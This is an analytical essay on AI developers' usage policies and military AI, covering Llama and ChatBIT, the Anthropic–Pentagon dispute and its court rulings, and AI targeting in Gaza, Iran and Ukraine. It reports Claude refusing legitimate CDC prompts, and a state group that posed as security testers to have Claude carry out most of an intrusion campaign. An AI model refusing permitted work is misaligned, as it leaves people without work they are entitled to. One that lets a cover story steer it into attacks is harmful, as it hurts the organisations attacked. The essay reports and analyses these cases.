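On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's older Llama models into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and violated its acceptable use policy, which banned military applications. Three days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. One contractor, Scale AI, was adapting it for purposes quite close to ChatBIT's, including planning operations and identifying adversaries' weaknesses.

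The Reuters report probably didn't cause the exemption. Meta named more than a dozen partners, some already at work, and could hardly have arranged that over a weekend. It was therefore presumably already preparing to lift the ban for Americans when it cited the ban against the Chinese researchers.

Meta's policy listed military uses among the things that nobody should do with Llama, so readers could reasonably take it as a judgement about the use. One defence of Meta is that it objected only to the lack of permission, and the owner of a model can license it to one user and refuse another without hypocrisy. This defence would be more convincing if the policy had said that military users needed Meta's approval.

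Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, offered a better defence, arguing that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models, which anyone can download, did better than Chinese ones. He also promised responsible and ethical uses. Meta could consistently object to Alibaba giving its models to the Chinese military if the rule is that companies may supply only democracies, but not if any company may arm its own country. Meta's later decisions fit the democracy rule better, since it extended the exemption to close allies and then, in 2025, to more countries in Europe and Asia. But it never published criteria that a democracy outside these alliances could meet.

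The ban also restrained the wrong people. Meta can't take back a model that someone has already downloaded, so the Chinese researchers could ignore the policy, while American contractors obeyed it because they faced legal and reputational risks. This is a good argument against the original ban, but it applies equally to law-abiding contractors in any country.

### Anthropic and offensive cyber operations

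Unlike Meta, Anthropic runs its commercial models on systems it can monitor. In November 2025 it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. The hackers had told Claude they were testing defences for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. It closed the accounts and warned the victims.

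Two months later, Anthropic's terms for the Department of War permitted "offensive cyber operations", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. They also permitted foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, and had fewer restrictions overall than the commercial policy. They still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court dates these terms only to January 2026, so they may or may not have applied when Anthropic published its report on the Chinese group.

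Anthropic had earlier suggested stricter terms. When it announced its exceptions for government agencies in June 2024, it said its restrictions on malicious cyber operations would remain. Either Anthropic never considered an attack by the US government "malicious", or it later widened the exemption. Either way, someone who read only the announcement would have expected the terms to forbid more than they did.

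Anthropic complained that the Chinese hackers lied about who they were and broke the terms they had accepted, and it could consistently object to the same deception by an American agency. But Anthropic also described AI-run espionage in its report as a danger to the organisations attacked, and a contract between the attacker and the model's developer doesn't make an attack less harmful to them. If a Chinese developer signed such a contract with Chinese intelligence, Anthropic would surely still see the espionage as a danger.

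Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a more principled answer. He argues that democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies and should accept firm limits on its use at home. Any country could in principle be a democracy and so meet that condition. Many people would also distinguish between disabling an enemy's air defences and stealing secrets from a chemical company.

Anthropic's exemption relies on these distinctions, but according to the court, the company can't directly see how the Department uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its terms. The court's order doesn't describe any actual cyber operation, so at most it shows a double standard in what Anthropic permits, not in what the Department did.

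### Copied outputs and copied books

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers commonly use it on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. In January 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

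DeepSeek had addressed the earlier suspicion in a 2025 *Nature* article, writing that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included those answers deliberately. Accidental inclusion is plausible for text on the web, but it wouldn't explain thousands of fake accounts, if Anthropic's description of them is accurate.

Authors and publishers accuse the same American companies of copying their work, so they found the complaints hard to take seriously. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI told a committee of the British House of Lords that nobody could train leading AI models without copyrighted material. It argues that such training is legal in the United States as fair use, an exception to copyright. The companies also point out that a model trained on a novel doesn't replace the novel, whereas a model distilled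 from Claude competes directly with Claude.

This difference is real for novels but weaker for news, since a reader who gets the facts from a chatbot may not visit the newspaper. The law doesn't clearly favour the AI companies either, because American copyright requires a human author, so a model's answers probably have less protection than the books it was trained on. The companies' best claim against distillation is that their rivals broke the terms of access and lied to get around the blocks.

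Anthropic faces a very similar claim. The discussion site Reddit sued it in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had collected users' posts for training in breach of the site's terms, and that its software had accessed the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked the software from doing so. Anthropic disputes this. If Reddit is right, both cases involve a company taking training material by automated means after the owner had forbidden it, and Anthropic could not defend one while condemning the other. The Chinese companies' conduct would still be more deceptive because they used fake accounts.

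Anthropic also downloaded millions of pirated books. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. Accusations of hypocrisy probably had little to do with the settlement, because the company faced a trial that could have cost it far more.

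## Military rules on AI compared with reported use in war

The main military rules on AI are public, but what is known about how militaries use AI in war comes mostly from anonymous soldiers, manufacturers and official statements. Whether alarming conduct broke a rule depends on the rule's exact wording.

### What the US directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 mainly governs the design of autonomous weapons, which must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment." Troops who use the weapons must take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and their orders on when to fire. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing an area, a period and a type of target, then releasing a weapon that finds the targets itself. If the weapon cannot finish within the time and area the commander intended,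 it must stop or ask for further instructions.

In the first of the two senior reviews, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people who aren't targets. They also check that test plans exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second review, before fielding, a similar panel checks that tests have shown the weapon works under realistic conditions and that someone will monitor it. The weapon needs both approvals again after any substantial change to its algorithms, targets or mission.

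The first senior review is required before formal development, which begins only after a preliminary design review, so a lot of work can happen before senior officials review a weapon. The term "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Some defensive weapons are exempt from senior review, including operator-supervised guns that shoot down missiles attacking a base.

The waiver for urgent military need removes the senior reviews but leaves the design requirement, the testing and the ordinary legal review in place. The officials who conduct the senior reviews are the ones who can request the waiver, and the directive sets no expiry date for it. Congress has since required reports on approvals and waivers, but the public learns much less. The Pentagon told reporters it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD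 stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and this exclusion is probably its most important part for recent wars. If software searches through intelligence and suggests a building as a target, and an officer then orders an ordinary aircraft to bomb it, the directive generally does not cover the software. Most reported uses of AI in Gaza, Venezuela and Iran are of this kind.

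### Broader principles, and a British rule

The Department's five ethical principles, adopted in 2020, do cover such software. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceable means that the relevant staff understand how a system works and can audit it, and governable means that they can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. But the principles do not specify how well staff must understand a system or how reliable it must be.

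The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. They commit to legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, and training to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough checking. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed from November 2023 left this out.

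Britain's Ministry of Defence published a policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in 2022. It rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The policy says real-time supervision can be an unnecessary constraint, for example when a warship must stop a hypersonic missile faster than a person could react. People can then exercise control earlier, through the weapon's design and the limits they set on its use. This is sensible for missile defence, but "context-appropriate" is so vague that the rule is hard to violate.

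| Rule | Covers software that only suggests targets? | What it requires of people | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Generally not | Appropriate judgment and care | The Department |
| US ethical principles (2020) | Yes | Appropriate judgment, care and understanding | The Department |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | Appropriate care, and training against automation bias | Each state, by dropping its endorsement |
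| British policy (2022) | Yes | Context-appropriate involvement | The Ministry of Defence |

### What changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders a new AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026) described military AI as a race and told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Its dispute with Anthropic over such language became public soon afterwards. Under such a clause, a supplier can't add restrictions where the law has none. For example, the law of war requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify a target, but doesn't say how long an officer must spend on it.

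The strategy also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it listed testing and certification among the possible barriers. Directive 3000.09 isn't a statute, but the memorandum doesn't make clear whether the board can waive the directive's reviews or whether only the deputy secretary still can. If the board can, the Department has a second way to bypass the reviews, one that doesn't require urgent military need.

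President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June, a date given by Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year after that. The Department does not appear to have published a new edition, so the 2023 text is still the one to compare with the military's conduct.

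NSPM-11 gives some idea of what the new edition may contain. It requires AI to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who watches a weapon and can stop it would satisfy that definition without approving anything in advance. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks, including attacks on American troops by their own weapons. He added that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident, which would give adversaries a reason to provoke one.

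The same memorandum "rescinds and replaces" President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with "associated guidance", which included a list of forbidden uses. Agencies could not, for instance, remove people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons, or use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight. NSPM-11 therefore seems to have revised the limits by withdrawing these published bans, although the governance policy it also orders could restore some of them.

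NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Without a definition of "appropriate", nobody can check whether the accusation is fair by applying the same standard to American and Chinese weapons.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that in April the military revised its doctrine for choosing targets. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so the revision became known only because Bloomberg's reporters saw the document. The new text describes current practice as a human starting each action, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also cautions against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for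 obeying the law. Because the new chapter is about the future, it doesn't authorise any weapon today.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the memo, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

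These answers don't prove a breach. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the guidelines are a memo, not a formal instruction, and some projects were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps. But Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with a strategy built on the same guidelines, so the gaps could become breaches if any of these weapons are fielded unchanged. For now, the empty posts look more like the start of an unannounced lapse.

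The offices that work to prevent civilian deaths face similar pressure. The Department opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023, but in March 2025 news organisations reported that Hegseth's Pentagon planned to close it, along with the policy office for civilian harm. Congress had written the centre into law, so the Department can't lawfully abolish it without Congress, but it can leave the centre with few staff and little influence. The April targeting doctrine nevertheless contains more on reducing civilian harm than its predecessor did.

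Preparations for autonomous warfare are moving faster. On 30 September Hegseth ordered work towards a command for it by October 2027, and the Army wants to field autonomous fires (artillery and similar weapons) by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The directive permits this if the weapons pass review. But an armed service that has planned around a kind of weapon has a strong reason to read "appropriate" loosely, as the German navy did with its rules on submarines.

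### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed account of AI in targeting is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*, which +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and been directly involved in using AI to choose targets. They described a system called Lavender that scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

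According to the officers, analysts checked a sample of several hundred names and judged the system about 90% accurate. About two weeks into the war, the army let units adopt its lists of junior militants without looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer spent around 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man, and said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A second program sent an alert when a marked man entered his home, and the air force often bombed him there. Two of the officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

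The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is a terrorist. It described its system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

This denial rules out less than it seems to. A database that cross-references intelligence can also rank people, and a statement of what the directives require does not show what analysts did in October 2023. The military did flatly reject the claim about prediction. But in early 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a machine-learning tool that found new suspects by comparing people with known militants. He said that the army had used it in the 2021 fighting in Gaza and that people made the decisions.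 That tool may not have been Lavender, but his account makes such a broad denial hard to accept.

Readers of the six officers' testimony can't tell what posts they held, whether several of them watched the same unit, or whether anger about the war influenced what they remembered. People troubled by a practice are also more likely to talk to a journalist than people who thought it worked well. Nobody has published Lavender's records, so the officers are the only source for the 37,000 names and the 10% error rate. Some of them described conduct that reflects badly on themselves, which counts in their favour.

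Other reporting supports some of the account. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike on even a low-ranking militant. The newspaper had interviewed more than a hundred soldiers and officials and reviewed military records. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October 2023 but maintained that its forces obeyed the law.

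An officer who approved a strike within the new limit on civilian deaths was therefore complying with a rule that the army had loosened hours into the war, though the strike could still have been unlawful. But if the officers are right, the 20-second checks fell short of the independent examination that the military says its directives require. The requirement seems to have stayed in the directives while commanders told units they could skip it. This conclusion depends on anonymous testimony about practice and an official summary of directives that outsiders can't read.

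### When approval takes seconds

If a rule requires a person to make the final decision to attack, an officer who looks at a screen for 20 seconds and presses a key has complied with it. Such a rule is presumably meant to ensure that someone notices when the machine is wrong and can be held responsible for the decision. Whether a 20-second review achieves this depends on what the officer can find out in that time.

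If a system marks N people, a share e of them wrongly, and the reviewer catches a share c of the mistakes, then N × e × (1 − c) wrong names get through. With 37,000 names and an error rate of 10%, the system wrongly marks 3,700 people. A reviewer who catches 80% of these mistakes lets 740 through, while one who catches 5% lets 3,515 through, almost as many as with no review. These figures are not estimates of deaths, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list.

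The officers' account suggests that c was low. They said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, rescue workers or relatives of militants because their communications resembled those of militants. It also sometimes marked a man who happened to have a militant's old phone. Most of those people were men, so confirming a target's sex would not have revealed the mistake. A useful check needs information that the machine either misread or didn't use, and time to study it.

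Fifty officers working ten-hour days could review all 37,000 names in less than half a day at 20 seconds each, but would need 37 days at half an hour each. An army that wants the machine's speed therefore has a reason to keep human review but make it brief, which satisfies the rule and saves weeks.

A quick final approval can still be meaningful if analysts have already spent days on the target, since the last officer may only need to confirm that nothing has changed. Someone defending a ship from a missile has to act quickly, and a mistake is less likely to kill a civilian. The total time people spend on the evidence is therefore a better measure of human review than the length of the final step. According to the six officers, the earlier human work on junior militants had largely disappeared as well.

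Even trained crews find it hard to overrule a machine. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, operating under human supervision, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the batteries ran largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software. The Political Declaration's commitment on automation bias addresses this problem, but training can do little to help an officer who has 20 seconds and no other source of information.

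A rule would be harder to satisfy with a cursory review if it required the reviewer to record the evidence for each target or limited how many targets one person could approve in an hour. An army could also mix known mistakes into the target list and measure how many its reviewers catch, which would estimate c directly. None of the four rules in the table requires any of these measures.

### Venezuela and Iran

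On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. In February, The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir. Anthropic would not confirm this but said any use of Claude had to comply with its policies.

The report didn't establish what Claude did, so it doesn't show whether any rules were broken. Summarising intelligence about Maduro's movements would have been compatible with the Department's rules and with Anthropic's terms for military customers, which permitted foreign intelligence analysis. Directing a weapon without human control would have violated Anthropic's terms, but nobody has reported that Claude did so. The report does show that a commercial model had probably been used close enough to combat for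 the supplier's limits to matter, and that the public, and perhaps the supplier, could not tell whether those limits were followed.

The evidence is similar for the war with Iran, which began at the end of February. NDTV reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's tools in its Iran operations, but does not say what they were used for. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American forces there, publicly confirmed that they were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data. He said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, and that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

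Cooper's statement that a person gave the final approval may be true, but it leaves out how long that person had, what evidence they saw and how often they rejected a suggestion. Outsiders would need those facts to judge whether the approval was a real decision or a formality. US Central Command reported hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but that pace doesn't answer the question either, because planners may have studied many of those targets for years.

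A Pentagon official later gave Bloomberg a broader assurance that the Department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The US Navy has for decades had guns, such as the Phalanx, that can detect and shoot down missiles on their own, and Directive 3000.09 has a category for supervised autonomous weapons of this type. The assurance is true only under an unstated definition of "AI technologies" that excludes these weapons. The official may well have had that definition in mind, since the Phalanx is much older than modern AI.

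One strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation. Bloomberg's account doesn't link the strike to AI, so it isn't evidence that an AI rule failed, but it illustrates that human control doesn't guarantee a good decision. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help, for example by checking targets against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such a check would give the officer new information, unlike software that lists targets faster, which only adds to what the officer has to approve.

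On the public evidence, American use of AI in Iran was consistent with the military's own rules, which are permissive. No report shows a breach of Directive 3000.09, which barely applies to software that analyses intelligence. It is unknown whether the Department met its own principles on traceable and reliable AI, because checking this would require records of how the tools performed.

### Drones in Ukraine

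Ukraine has a stronger military reason than any of these armies to let a weapon act alone, because Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres of the flight. A drone that can finish the attack by itself can still hit its target.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, interviewed Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She found that many drones could steer themselves to a target after an operator had chosen it, which raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. She didn't find fully autonomous weapons in regular use, and people still selected the targets.

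The American directive, the best-known military rule on AI, doesn't bind Ukraine, but its definitions are useful for comparison. It classes a weapon that homes in on a target selected by an operator as semi-autonomous. These drones, the best-documented form of autonomy in the war, would therefore comply with the directive without a senior review.

Reports of anything beyond that are weaker. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. Saker has an interest in making such a claim, and nobody has independently confirmed it. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets using an onboard AI computer. This account comes from Russia's enemy, though captured hardware is better evidence of a drone's capabilities than a manufacturer's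 claim. It still doesn't show whether the drone's operators used that mode in a particular attack.

Even a confirmed autonomous strike would not clearly break a Ukrainian promise. In early 2023, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital affairs, called fully autonomous killer drones a logical and inevitable next step, which suggests that the government had not ruled them out. The evidence from Ukraine therefore does not show a military either breaking a self-imposed limit or keeping one under pressure.

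A rule that a person must choose each target could weaken without anyone deciding to drop it. When a drone guides itself for the last 300 metres, the operator has usually just seen the target. As engineers extend that distance to several kilometres, the tank the operator chose may drive under trees, and the drone may find a different one. If the software accepts the second tank as a close enough match, the drone has selected the target, although its manual may still describe it as a weapon that attacks only what a person has chosen.

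## The Anthropic dispute with the Pentagon and the contracts rivals signed

Outsiders know little about how the US military used Claude in Venezuela or Iran, but much more about Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over the limits on that use, because Anthropic's lawsuits made emails, memoranda and sworn statements public. These records document both a strong incentive to drop a limit and a refusal to drop it, which outsiders rarely get to see together.

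### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to an August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Department had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms barred the Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department raised no security concern about either restriction, so Anthropic had lost little by keeping them.

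That changed in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum then made such a clause standard for AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to remove all its restrictions except the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

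Anthropic made large concessions. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report from the conservative news site RedState, the permitted uses included weapons development as well as offensive cyber operations and intelligence work. If that is right, Anthropic had exempted the military from one of the best-known bans in its public usage policy. The company kept two limits under pressure but gave up many others.

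Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei's reasons for the limits Anthropic proposed were mostly technical. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He wrote that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's military expertise.

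Anthropic also argued that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had set it up. That reason would still apply if a later Claude were reliable enough to choose targets, whereas the technical objection to autonomous weapons would not. The record can't show whether Anthropic would still refuse in that case.

The Department's main worry was that a commander could not be sure what Claude would do. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Few officers would want to call a supplier during an operation, though Anthropic may have meant this as a concession. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState, Anthropic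 submitted news reports identifying the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Department that he had no objection to that use, and the California court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The argument has force, because voters can remove a government but not a software company, and soldiers could be killed if a system fails to carry out an order in battle because of its supplier's limits. It is a good reason for the Department to buy from someone else, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do.

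Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding meant to keep dangerous products out of government systems, and to stop the Department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

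Amodei refused in public on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted.

### The exclusion

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a company that sold boots to the Army could no longer use Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed this wider ban.

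Michael set out the formal justification in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth completed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

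Hegseth had made two designations under two statutes, and Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains why this led to two lawsuits. Anthropic challenged one designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in a federal trial court in California. Challenges under the other statute go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so that court was not reviewing the California judge's decision.

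### Two courts, two explanations

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" in their announcements, and Michael's memorandum repeatedly cited Anthropic's statements to the press.

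The government replied that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, the restrictions had existed for two years, but no one in the Department mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was public. Second, government lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. If that was the danger, signing the contract on 27 February would not have removed it.

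Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before punishing it. Anthropic could then have corrected the government's basic mistake by explaining that it cannot change or switch off a model already running on the Department's systems. A new model has to replace the old one, and the Department tests each model first. The Department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

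Michael's friendly email of 4 March counts against the government's position, but not conclusively. A buyer could sincerely consider a product dangerous with a certain clause and acceptable without it, and so keep negotiating. But Michael had described Anthropic as a "hostile party" that might sabotage Claude, and a new clause would do little to reassure anyone who believed that.

Lin left the Department free to stop buying Claude. She objected to the punishment that went beyond an ordinary end to the contract.

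The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges stressed that AI is unpredictable. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

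On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly than the statute in the California case.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
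|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do to a product or system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
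| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

According to National Law Review, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. This statute covers what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive. Katsas, quoted by RedState, accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but called the manipulation a "certainty", since the company openly practises it. The majority agreed that § 3252, which refers to an adversary, more clearly requires hostile intent. The two courts therefore don't disagree about what either statute means.

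The majority also found no link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisals, and the Department had kept negotiating after Amodei published essays calling for limits. Katsas accepted that the Department could make a "clean break" with Claude instead of slowly reviewing every system that used it. He held that the Department could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards because it had reason to act quickly.

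Lin and Katsas reached opposite conclusions with the same kind of argument. Lin reasoned that the restrictions couldn't have caused the punishment because the Department had tolerated them for two years, and Katsas reasoned that the advocacy couldn't have caused it because the Department had tolerated that for years too. Neither was new by late 2025. The Department's demand for all lawful uses was new, and it explains why the relationship broke down. The public quarrel in February, also new, better explains why the government went much further than ending a contract. Lin was judging the whole campaign, including the ban on private business with Anthropic, while Katsas was judging a narrower order about the Department's own supplies. Each judge's explanation is a fairly good fit for the measures that judge reviewed.

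In her dissent, Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from its neighbours in the list, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Lawyers often read lists this way. The majority has a reasonable answer, because "extract data" is in the same list and needn't be malicious. But Henderson's warning about the consequences is harder to dismiss. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her view that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being labelled a threat to national security. She believed that Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

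On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals make a rehearing plausible, but they are all successful requests, and courts reject most requests of this kind. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

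### A limit trained into the model

A company can write a limit into a contract, train it into the model, or do both. A contract clause depends on the customer's honesty, particularly when the supplier can't see how the customer uses the model. Training the model to refuse works without monitoring and makes the limit considerably firmer, although users can sometimes trick a model into doing what it normally refuses to do.

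In the D.C. Circuit's reading, a supplier that can enforce its own limits is also a greater legal risk. The majority reasoned, as quoted by MeriTalk, that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

The California court had found that Anthropic could not enforce its terms for the Department by technical means, and described them as purely contractual. That can be true of a model already delivered, which Anthropic can't change, even if the company can train refusals into the next one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The D.C. Circuit relied instead on Anthropic's role in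 training, possible updates, and past refusals that the company had since fixed.

The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. In 2025 its staff were using the commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of their prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The episode shows that restrictions meant for the general public can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence that Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, would fail in combat.

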